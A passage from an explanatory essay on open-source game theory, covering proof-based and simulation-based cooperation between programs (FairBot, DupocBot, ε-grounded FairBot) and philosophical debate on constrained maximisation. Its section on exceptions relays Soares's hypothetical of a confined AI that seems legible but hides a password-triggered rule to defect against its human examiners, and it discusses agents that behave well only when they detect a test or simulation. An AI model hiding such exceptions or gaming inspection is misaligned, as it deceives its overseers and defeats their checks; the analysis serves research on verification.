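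The conditional resembles what an agent would want to learn from an incomplete simulation, which is how the opponent's choice depends on the agent's. But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false or Q is true, even if the two are unrelated. CIMCIC therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates no matter what its opponent does.

A related program, DIMCID, defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that it defects against every program, including CooperateBot, if it can search through long enough proofs. A proof that DIMCID will defect also proves the conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.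 Such a proof would therefore lead DIMCID to defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

CIMCIC avoids this problem because it would cooperate if it found a proof that it was going to defect. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so CIMCIC can't find such a proof in a system that proves only truths. Filan suggested another variant, which cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, the opponent defects". Two copies of this variant cooperate with each other, but it also cooperates with DefectBot, which exploits it.

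### What a fair player could be thinking

The derivation shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it is hard to imagine reasoning through Ψ as one of them. The August 2026 essay *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* changes the definition of fairness, following a suggestion by James Payor, to find a more natural line of thought.

The essay defines betrayal as defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A fair player, on the new definition, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. If A and B stand for the two players' cooperation, the first player's rule is to cooperate if and only if □(□A → B). The reasoning then takes two steps:

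- A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose it can prove that its opponent cooperates. An opponent that cooperates isn't betraying it, so it can also prove that it won't be betrayed, and it cooperates.
- If a player knows that its opponent is fair, it knows that the opponent won't betray it. So it cooperates.

Neither step uses Löb's theorem, and a player could actually reason this way. The theorem is still needed to show that the new definition is equivalent to the old one, so the essay doesn't give a more elementary explanation of why the original FairBot cooperates with itself. But a programmer could write the new rule directly into an agent, and cooperation between two such agents would then follow from the short argument.

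One commenter thought it odd to treat betrayal as the opponent's choice, since an opponent can betray a player only if there is a proof that the player cooperates, and whether that proof exists also depends on the player.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above can't be implemented as a program, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. A real program has to stop searching at some point. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and its 2019 journal version, Andrew Critch considered a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters. Later papers call it DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

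If k is too small, two DupocBots find nothing and defect. Critch showed that they cooperate whenever k is large enough. His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, a proof of p(k) of at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true:

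⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then, if f grows fast enough, there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k.

How fast f must grow depends on two things that lengthen the argument. The argument has to mention k, which takes about log k characters to write. It also has to prove that certain proofs exist, which may take more characters than the proofs themselves. If ℰ(n) is the length needed to prove that an n-character proof exists, f(k) must eventually exceed ℰ(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expected ℰ(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed proof system, in which case f only has to outgrow log k. DupocBot meets this condition easily because its f(k) is k. When k is a trillion, log k is about 40 in base 2.

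The two programs don't need the same proof-length limit, or even the same code. Critch proved that any two agents cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, both limits are above some threshold, and each allows extra proof length for an opponent with longer code. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

The proof search is a bigger obstacle. Critch and colleagues' programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 characters. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Two programs that happen to try the right proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second, whereas two ε-grounded FairBots with a small ε would go through many nested simulations. Programs that rely on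 such shortcuts have less freedom to differ in how they are written. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would let an ordinary computer run DupocBot against itself. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still considered the full search impractical, and worked out their programs' behavior by proof instead of running them.

Limiting proof length causes a further problem for PrudentBot, which has to prove that another program's search fails. Without a limit, it uses a stronger proof system for this. With a limit of k characters, it may have to prove within k characters that there is no proof of up to k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that this isn't always possible. They describe a program that searches for a proof, within the limit, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The search must fail, because finding a proof would make the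 program cooperate and the proof false, so the program defects. No proof that the search fails can fit within the limit, because it would also prove that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote a PrudentBot that uses proofs of limited length, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with its own copies. It cooperates with both if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both. This question is tied to an unsolved problem in logic: whether a system can prove in about n characters that none of its proofs of up to n characters leads to a contradiction.

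### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues also left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they should act in opposite ways. This argument is incomplete because the proof checker inside each program doesn't swap the two actions, so a fact about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding fact about defection.

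Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system in which the swap is exact. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, so this statement becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but then DupocBot would have proved something false. So both fail, and by default DupocBot defects and earns 4, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. This holds for every limit k.

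DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a defector, but it can exploit a cooperative opponent if it fails to find a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines establish that the system can prove the existence of its own proofs without much extra length. Critch and colleagues had assumed this, with the length growing in proportion to that of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs much shorter than k. The formalization settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings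 among twelve programs, counting each program against itself, and shows how the other nine depend on whether proofs that a search fails can fit within the limit.

### Proofs and simulations together

Two developers who want their systems to cooperate don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let F be "FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot" and E be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

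1. □E → F, because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. F → E, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies what FairBot does.
3. □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.
4. E, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of E and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot does the same. For FairBot, an opponent that copies it is much like a second FairBot. But the simulating program usually has to run FairBot's whole proof search to determine whether FairBot cooperates.

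CIMCIC's case is easier still. The statement "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, so Löb's theorem isn't necessary.

PrudentBot needs a small change because the random draw prevents it from proving that ε-grounded FairBot always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1−ε, which is 0.99 when ε is 0.01. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot copies the defection with probability 1−ε.

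With θ in that range and ε above 0 but no more than 2/3, any two of the four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. Oesterheld's proofs do not account for limits on proof length. With such limits, some of the results involving PrudentBot may fail, as Duclaux and colleagues found for PrudentBot against DupocBot.

### What anyone can prove about a neural network

Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach, but he told Filan in their conversation that there may be few real programs anyone can prove much about. The derivations above work because one line of FairBot's code determines what it does once a proof exists. A large neural network computes its output with a huge number of arithmetic operations on learned values, and nobody knows a similarly simple fact about it that would let them prove it will cooperate.

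Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is a proof of what the program does, so someone could prove what it does on a particular input by writing out the whole computation. But such a proof has no advantage over simulation, and the regress returns if the network's choice depends on a similar analysis of the other agent.

DupocBot doesn't cooperate with an opponent it can't analyse, however cooperative that opponent is. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it rewards developers for building agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. But it may rule out cooperation for developers who can build capable agents only as large neural networks.

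Critch and colleagues relax the requirement slightly with a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two such programs with large proof limits meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q−1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95. This allows for randomness in the opponent's behaviour, but the program still has to prove something about that behaviour.

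Filan regards the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs. He hopes something like Löb's theorem also holds for beliefs that fall short of proof, but doesn't know whether it does. Critch and colleagues think their results could extend to other kinds of reasoning if an agent can derive beliefs from one another and can also reason about those derivations and the resources they require. Oesterheld also sees the proofs as a kind of metaphor, but thinks the mathematics differs somewhat from how real systems would work. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, could identify features that other agents can reason about. Their results concern toy programs, most of them only a few lines long.

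## What the verification must establish

An agent that can't prove what its opponent will do has to infer it from what it has learned about the opponent's procedure. Suppose agent A has examined agent B and certified it as clean. It follows that both will cooperate only if six things are true:

1. B's choice depends on A's.
2. B cooperates if A does and defects if A doesn't.
3. B can certify A.
4. B will finish doing so within its limits on time and computing power.
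5. No other part of B overrides the procedure that A examined.
6. A and B mean the same outcome by "cooperate".

If all six hold, A has a reason to cooperate. B needs the same six things to be true of A.

The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who always take the action with the best expected result for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate if they think others are likely enough to do the same. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) states the rule for two players: a constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects more from cooperating than it would get from mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 3x to an agent whose opponent cooperates with probability x, so a constrained maximiser cooperates when x is above 1/3, even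 though defecting would be worth 1 + 3x.

Gauthier argued that agents who can see each other's dispositions do better as constrained maximisers, because others will then cooperate with them. His critics found several gaps in the argument, and most of these gaps reappear when the agents are programs.

### Whether B will act on its disposition

A CDT agent denies that B's choice depends on A's, since nothing A does during the game changes what B does. Gauthier avoided this problem by having agents choose a disposition before they choose an action. Others can see a disposition and respond to it, so adopting one causally affects what they do. The same is true of a developer's choice of which program to submit.

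But an agent might adopt a disposition and then not act on it. According to Mintoff, the philosophers David Lewis and Gregory Kavka objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to do something irrational. Kavka cites Thomas Schelling's example of a small country that deters a much larger neighbour from invading by becoming disposed to resist, although resisting would be irrational once the invasion had begun. Gauthier replied that a fully rational agent assesses whole policies and lets the policy govern each action. Kavka thought that a rational agent should reconsider a plan when the stakes are high and the plan can no longer achieve its purpose.

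A needs to know whether B will reconsider, as Kavka recommends, once A's cooperation is settled, but not who is right about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about transparent players in general, questioning why a player would carry out an intention that it would gain by ignoring. If B is a fixed program, A can find out whether B will reconsider by reading its code, because the code determines any reconsidering. If B can rewrite itself, A must also examine whatever determines when it does so.

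### An opponent that cooperates too readily

A must verify that B will cooperate if A cooperates and defect if A defects. The second condition matters even though an opponent that cooperated regardless would pose no danger to A. If A wants only its own points, it will defect against such an opponent, as an LDT agent does against CooperateBot, and the argument no longer leads to mutual cooperation.

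Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate with unconditional cooperators, which the philosopher Peter Danielson thought they had no reason to do. For *Artificial Morality* (1992), he wrote programs that could read each other's strategies before playing a single prisoner's dilemma, including a "reciprocal cooperator" that cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on its own. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the two types to merchants. Gauthier's merchant always sells at a fair price, while Danielson's does so only if the buyer bargains for it. The two types earn the same against defectors and against both kinds of conditional cooperator, but Danielson's earns 4 against an unconditional cooperator where Gauthier's earns 3. PrudentBot similarly defects against CooperateBot.

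Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator, which defects against unconditional cooperators, a moral monster. Danielson defended it by arguing that, in a whole population, agents who cooperate with unconditional cooperators help them survive and so indirectly support the defectors who exploit them. Philipps likens Danielson's policy to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps thinks the policy shows that morality can't be derived from rationality alone, because applying it to people would mean eliminating the weak so that others can't prey on them.

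The dispute affects how much A has to verify. A constrained maximiser only has to establish that B will cooperate with it, whereas a reciprocal cooperator must also establish what B would do if A defected, even though A will not defect if all goes well. B's developer therefore has a reason to make B's readiness to retaliate as easy to see as its readiness to cooperate.

### Two agents waiting for each other

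Suppose that A and B are both constrained maximisers and can see each other's dispositions perfectly. Each knows that the other will cooperate if it expects cooperation. Mintoff points out, as several earlier critics had, that we can't infer from this what either will do. If both expect the same thing, whether cooperation or defection, both will do it. Each may wait for the other to move first, like two programs that only copy each other.

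One repair is to redefine a constrained maximiser as an agent that cooperates with exactly those it believes to be constrained maximisers. Two transparent ones would then cooperate, but the definition is circular. To find out whether B is a constrained maximiser, A has to find out whether B cooperates with constrained maximisers and nobody else, and for that A must already know which agents those are. Holly Smith made this charge in 1991 against a similar suggestion of Danielson's. Mintoff grants that circular definitions can be harmless. It may be true by definition that red things are those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions, but most people already know what red is, whereas nobody has an independent grasp of what a constrained maximiser is.

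Richmond Campbell tried to break the circle with a separate property, R. He defined a constrained maximiser as an agent that has R and cooperates with exactly those agents it believes have R. R can't be "will cooperate", because a constrained maximiser surrounded by defectors doesn't cooperate. Campbell proposed defining R through a version of the dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. An agent has R if it is ready to return cooperation when it moves second. Mintoff changed "is ready to" to "would", since two agents can both be ready to cooperate and still keep each other waiting.

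Even the stricter version fails with an agent that is trustworthy but untrusting. This agent has R because it would return cooperation if it moved second, but when both players move at once, it defects to avoid being exploited. An agent that followed Campbell's definition would cooperate with it despite knowing it would defect, and would get a payoff of 0.

Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the self-recognising program) had avoided such circles by arranging strategies in levels. At the lowest level, both players cooperate or defect. At the second, one player can make its action depend on the other's, using any of the four functions in Yudkowsky's one-argument condition. At the third, the other player can respond to the function chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an equilibrium at this level in which one player imitates and the other cooperates only with imitators. Both get 3,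 but they must play different roles. The scheme doesn't assign these roles, and two AI systems with the same design would probably choose the same one.

The charge of circularity is more damaging to definitions than to programs. A programmer only has to write instructions that lead to cooperation, not define a constrained maximiser. Danielson wrote approximations of both Gauthier's type and his own that cooperate with their own copies, although they risk an endless loop with some opponents. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, even though FairBot's rule looks just as circular.

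### Certifying "niceness" by inspection

A property much like Campbell's reappeared in August 2026 in the second test in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, after the post's simulation test had failed. The post calls a program nice if it won't try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. Its author hoped that programs could check each other's code for this property, so that nice programs would cooperate with one another and defect against exploiters without having to run a simulation.

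The inspecting program works in three steps:

- It takes the opponent's source code and replaces every call to the inspector with the result "cooperate".
- It analyses the edited code to see whether it can still defect.
- It cooperates if the edited code can't defect, and otherwise defects.

A nice program should defect only when a simulation shows its opponent defecting, so it should never defect if every simulation returns "cooperate". ε-grounded FairBot passes because it either cooperates outright or copies a result that the edit has changed to "cooperate". The edit also makes the analysis much simpler, since the opponent's code no longer refers to the inspector's reasoning.

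A program could exploit the first version of the test by running its opponent against DefectBot and copying the result. Few sensible opponents cooperate with DefectBot, so this program nearly always defects. But the edit also changed the result of that call to "cooperate", so the inspector certified the program as nice. The post therefore narrows the definition: a nice program cooperates with an opponent that it believes will cooperate *with it*. The inspector now replaces only the calls that compute how the inspector would treat the program under inspection. It also inserts its own source code wherever that program refers to its opponent, which exposes any clause that applies only to certain opponents. The rules of the game would have to forbid programs from disguising a call, for example by copying the opponent under another name and running the copy.

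Even with these changes, the inspector fails to certify its own copy. The copy edits and analyses its opponent's code instead of running it, so it contains no call for the inspector to replace. The analysis can't determine what the copy will do, so the inspector defects, as does the copy, and each earns 1.

The inspector could be extended to assume a favourable result whenever a program analyses an edited version of its opponent. But then a program could replace its opponent's code with a single instruction to defect, analyse that, and defect in response. The inspector would assume that this analysis had a favourable result and certify the program. The post reports finding no rule that accepts the inspector's copy but rejects such programs.

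*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* describes a fair player, which its author suggested is the provability version of a nice program. A fair player looks for a proof that its opponent won't betray it, and two fair players do cooperate. This suggests that the copy fails because of how the inspector looks for niceness, not because nice programs can't recognise one another.

### Running out of time

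The post's other counterexample is BudgetBot, which copies its opponent but won't wait long to find out what the opponent does:

```
run the opponent's program against me for at most one second
if it finishes: return whatever it returns
otherwise: defect
```

When the inspector replaces the simulation with "cooperate", nothing slow remains, so the time limit can't take effect. The inspector correctly certifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. In the actual game, though, BudgetBot has to simulate the inspector, including all its editing and analysis. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and earns 4, while the inspector gets 0.

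BudgetBot resembles Mintoff's trustworthy but untrusting agent, since it would return any cooperation that it had time to detect. According to the post, the problem isn't specific to inspection, because any agent with limited resources may fail to reach a conclusion about its opponent. A therefore has to consider how hard A is for B to understand, as well as what B is like. An agent that can be analysed quickly can expect cooperation from more opponents than one with the same disposition that takes longer to analyse.

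A commenter on the post suggested giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, or "gas". A program that starts a simulation gives it part of its own allowance, and that simulation can give part of its share to any simulation it starts. Allowances would at least let A calculate whether B has enough gas to simulate it. But the programs also need a rule for what to do when the gas runs out. If two programs copy each other and defect when the gas runs out, the innermost simulation defects and every program above it copies the defection. If they cooperate instead, an opponent can waste its gas whenever another program simulates it, and then defect in the real game.

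A random draw largely solves this for programs that defect by default. Two ε-grounded FairBots with ε at 0.01 and enough gas for 458 nested calls would each cooperate about 99% of the time, failing only when the chain of calls exceeds that limit.

### Exceptions that A can't see

Everything so far assumes that A understands the part of B that makes the decision. Soares's 2022 argument about LDT agents includes a case where this assumption fails. People have confined a powerful AI that wants only to make paperclips, and they consider releasing it in return for half of the reachable universe. They read its code without fully understanding it, but think it looks roughly like an LDT agent. They put the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50%, which gives them a quarter of the universe in expectation. Soares argues that they will get nothing, because they would also release a treacherous AI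 that looked the same to them, and treachery would earn it twice as many paperclips.

B's choice should therefore depend on whether A would have acted differently if B had been treacherous, not on how confident A is. Suppose A cooperates with probability s if B is going to cooperate, and with probability t if B is going to defect. Under the payoffs in the table, B expects 3s from cooperating and 1 + 3t from defecting, so cooperating is better only if s exceeds t by more than 1/3. If A can't tell the two cases apart, s equals t and B should defect, even if A is 99% sure that B isn't treacherous.

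An AI that would keep its side of a bargain benefits from being legible, because others can then see that it is reliable. Soares thinks an AI benefits even more from seeming legible while planning to defect. He imagines a mind that is mostly easy to understand but has a few obscure corners, which hide a rule to cooperate only with agents that can read its workings well enough to find a password, "potato". Another superintelligence finds the password and says it, and the two cooperate. The mind defects against the people who examined it, who understood most of it and saw nothing wrong.

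The AI in this example is a reliable partner for anyone who can read all of it. Even without a password, an LDT agent would have reason to defect against people who can't read it, because their cooperation, like a CooperateBot's, doesn't depend on its choice. Understanding 95% of an opponent may therefore be no safer than understanding half of it, since the exception can be in whatever part remains. Testing the opponent's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal the exception, because the opponent may behave well only when it detects a test.

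Other agents might refuse to deal with a mind that contains such a rule. Soares doubts that many would refuse on principle, or that losing their cooperation would outweigh the gains from exploitation. He is less sure about agents that refuse because the added complexity makes the mind too hard to read. Hidden parts let an agent exploit naive opponents but put off some cautious ones, and he doesn't know which effect is larger. Simple, readable code may be better if most opponents are cautious and about equally capable.

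Soares also argues that people who could verify such a bargain wouldn't need it. Confirming that an AI will help in return for something is harder than confirming that it will help unconditionally, so people who could do the former could build an unconditionally helpful AI instead. This argument applies less to two AI systems from different developers, since neither system can replace the other with a friendlier one.

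### Agreeing on what counts as cooperation

The rules of a prisoner's dilemma specify which action is cooperation. Mintoff distinguishes the problem of agreeing on a joint plan from that of carrying it out, and deliberately uses a case where only one agreement makes sense. In most real interactions, the agents have to solve both problems.

Suppose A can either take 1 point or give B 2, and B can either take 1 point or give A 3. Under the Nash bargaining solution, both give, so A gets 3 and B gets 2. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which agrees with Gauthier's bargaining rule here, A always gives and B gives 8/9 of the time, so A averages about 2.67 and B about 2.11. Now suppose A's program uses the first standard and B's uses the second, and each agent takes its point if the other doesn't meet its program's standard. A sees that B will sometimes take, so A takes. B sees this and takes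 too, and both get 1. This happens even though each has a conditional procedure with no hidden exceptions and would cooperate with its own copy. A more tolerant rule, such as Yudkowsky's for unfair demands, would preserve most of the gains from cooperation.

Soares describes a more basic misunderstanding, in which B honours the bargain but understands its terms differently. He imagines a human who wants half the universe turned into diamonds. The AI asks what a diamond is, and the human's answer, carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern, still leaves many details open. Someone who examined the AI would have to find both the right concept and a commitment, binding on the whole system, to act on it. Soares thinks that doing this for everything people value would require solving a large part of the AI alignment problem. Two systems that trade money or computing time have an easier task,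 because they can define the terms using a record that both can check.

### How reliable the check has to be

Gauthier described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. His model shows how accurate these judgements must be for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. Here, the constrained maximisers are the clean agents and the straightforward ones are the opportunists, who always defect.

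Let r be the share of clean agents in the population. When two clean agents meet, they recognise each other with probability p and both cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When a clean agent meets an opportunist, the opportunist fools it with probability q. Against another clean agent, a clean agent therefore averages 1 + 2p, and against an opportunist it averages 1 − q. Over the whole population, the averages are:

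- clean agent: 1 + 2rp − (1−r)q
- opportunist: 1 + 3rq

The clean agent does better if

p/q > (1 + 2r)/(2r).

| Share of clean agents (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.9, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.018 |

A check that approves everyone makes p equal to q, which is never good enough. A crude check is enough when most agents are clean, but when few are, a clean agent meets so many opportunists that even a small error rate leads to frequent exploitation. In the row for r = 0.1, with q at the limit of 0.15, a clean agent cooperates successfully in 9% of its encounters and is exploited in 13.5%.

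*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) criticises an earlier argument of Gauthier's for overlooking the risk of exploitation. Gauthier had reasoned that constrained maximisers must do better than straightforward maximisers because only they have some chance of cooperating successfully. The paper argues that this chance must be large enough to make up for the times they are exploited, and that the players need common knowledge of how good each of them is at detecting dispositions. Even a program that can read its opponent accurately can't predict the outcome without information about how well the opponent can read it.

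Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation. For example, two clean agents may judge each other differently, so that one cooperates while the other defects. This matters little with the payoffs used here. If each recognises the other independently with probability s, their average payoff is 1 + 2s, because a one-sided mistake gives the pair 4 points, halfway between the 6 from mutual cooperation and the 2 from mutual defection. The condition in the table then holds with s in place of p.

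A more serious problem is that the model treats r as given. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel asks what happens if an agent sees that others' dispositions may depend on its own. Franssen concludes that Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to treat other people's actions as responsive but their dispositions as fixed.

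If developers copy whichever type of agent is doing better, r will change over time. The two types do equally well when r equals q/(2(p−q)), which is 10% if p is 0.9 and q is 0.15, and 25% if q is 0.3. Clean agents do better and spread when r is above that value, and opportunists do when it is below. A population almost entirely of one type can therefore sustain itself, whichever type it is. The first few clean agents among opportunists will do worse than the rest unless they are almost impossible to fool or deal mainly with one another.

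The error rate q can change too, because opportunists have a reason to improve their disguise. When half the population is clean and q rises by 0.1, each opportunist gains 0.15 points and each clean agent loses 0.05. When more than a quarter of the population is clean, opportunists gain more from a better disguise than clean agents gain from an equally large improvement in detection. A check that works while clean agents are rare may therefore become less reliable as they become more common.

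## When a simulation is evidence about the real choice

Simulating another agent is useful only if that agent would do the same in the actual game. The simplest failure, as in the earlier test against CooperateBot, comes from simulating the other agent's play against a harmless stand-in. The other agent can read its opponent's code and cooperate only with the stand-in. ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by giving its opponent the same input in the simulation as in the game. But an agent may have other clues that it is in a simulation, such as a wrong clock, a broken internet connection, or mistakes in its data that real data wouldn't contain.

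Simulation can still work if these clues are unreliable enough. Suppose A runs B once and copies the result, and B cooperates only when it notices a clue that it is in a simulation. Let d be the probability that B notices a clue when it is in one, and f the probability that it thinks it has found one in the actual game. A then cooperates with probability d and B defects with probability 1−f, so B expects 3d + 1 − f. It could get 3 by always cooperating. Acting on the clues therefore pays only if

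3(1−d) + f < 1.

If B never mistakes an actual game for a simulation, it has to recognise more than two thirds of simulations. If it makes that mistake in 20% of actual games, it has to recognise more than 73% of simulations.

### Hiding which round is the last

Cooper and colleagues remove all clues about whether a program is being simulated. Their programs replay an imaginary repeated game by running one another on shortened copies of a shared list of random numbers. Each program receives only the other programs and random numbers as input, so it cannot check a clock.

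In the earlier example, ε was 0.1 and the list began 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The actual programs receive the whole list, and some of the simulated ones receive it without the first number. A program whose list begins 0.35, 0.04 could be one of those simulated programs, or it could be playing the actual game with a list that happens to begin that way. Removing the first few numbers from a random list leaves it random, so the program can't tell which. It can count the imaginary rounds before its own, but it can't tell how many come after.

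The actual game is the last round, but a program can't detect whether it is in that round, because its list doesn't show how many numbers are missing from the start. Cooperation can therefore survive, as it can in a repeated game with an unknown last round. If a program could detect the last round, cooperation would unravel, as it does in a repeated game of known length.

With ε at 0.01, a program has a 1% chance of being in the actual game, however many imaginary rounds it has seen. Suppose two players use grim trigger, and one considers defecting. If it is in the actual game, it gets 4 by defecting. Otherwise, the programs in later rounds see the defection, the actual game ends in mutual defection, and it gets 1. Defecting therefore averages 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting has the higher average only if ε is above 2/3, the same threshold as for ε-grounded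 FairBot.

### Paying to simulate the other player

In Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 model, only one player can simulate the other. The model takes any two-player game and lets the first player give up some payoff to learn exactly what the second player will do, then play the best reply. The second player knows about this option but can't tell whether the first player has used it.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it takes all $150,000, including Alice's savings. Without simulation, Alice walks away and neither gains anything. Bobble then shares enough of the source code for Alice to hire a programmer, for $7,000, to run the AI in isolation and see what it will do.

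It is not an equilibrium for Alice always to simulate and Bobble always to cooperate. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble could then rob her. Instead, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble defects 7% of the time. Neither can do better by changing its own behaviour:

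- Bobble gets $25,000 if it cooperates, because Alice always ends up trusting it. If it defects, it has a 1/6 chance of taking $150,000, which is also worth $25,000.
- Alice averages 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 if she simulates. If she trusts blindly, she averages 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, which is also $16,250.

Alice simulates 5/6 of the time even if simulation becomes cheaper, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The cost instead affects how often Bobble defects. If simulation costs $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time and Alice averages $23,750. If it costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk away. She may also walk away when simulation is cheap, because the original equilibrium, in which she expects Bobble to defect and doesn't simulate, still exists.

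The main theorem covers games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the second player could publicly commit to an action. In such games, apart from some with ties between payoffs, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player's best reply is to defect even if the second player commits to cooperating, so a simulator that always takes the best reply will defect whatever the simulation shows. One-sided simulation can make up for a lack of trust in the simulated player, but it doesn't remove the simulator's incentive to defect.

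In other games, simulation harms one or both players. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two partners who can start a business worth 100 to each. One of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but with 456,976 possibilities the attempt would almost certainly fail and lead to prison. If the second partner can easily simulate the first and learn the password, stealing the money becomes worthwhile. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

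Even free and voluntary simulation can hurt the simulator, as in the following game. The simulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other plays left | Other plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player plays left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds by playing down and gets 2. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the simulator always simulates before choosing. The other player then plays right, knowing that the simulator will see this and play up. This raises the other player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the simulator's from 2 to 1. As in the number game, the simulated player gains by moving logically first.

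Kovařík and colleagues assume that the agent Alice simulates is the one she will deal with, but note that the other party could supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. They also assume that the AI can't tell a simulation from reality, which they expect to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use an agent's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Before two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, they both watch a simulation of themselves playing it.

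A single simulation doesn't help agents cooperate if the simulated agents don't see a simulation themselves. Agents that have seen one know they are real, so each knows that its choice can no longer affect the other's, and both defect. This is like playing the prisoner's dilemma twice when only the second round counts.

The paper therefore gives the simulated agents the same device, so that each simulation can contain another. At each level, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running a simulation, which keeps the nesting from going on forever. The agents at the deepest level choose first, without seeing a simulation. Those one level up watch them and then choose, and so on up to the real agents, who see the results from every level below. With a 1% chance of stopping at each level, there are 99 simulations on average.

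An agent that sees five simulations knows that there are five levels below it, but not how many are above. It is n levels away from reality with probability 0.99ⁿ × 0.01, so it has a 1% chance of being real. Cooper and colleagues' programs are in the same position, so with grim trigger the agent again expects 1.03 from defecting and 3 from cooperating.

The main theorem states that joint simulation of this kind is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, meaning that the same strategies give the same expected payoffs in both. If p is the probability that the device runs another simulation, the proof has two steps:

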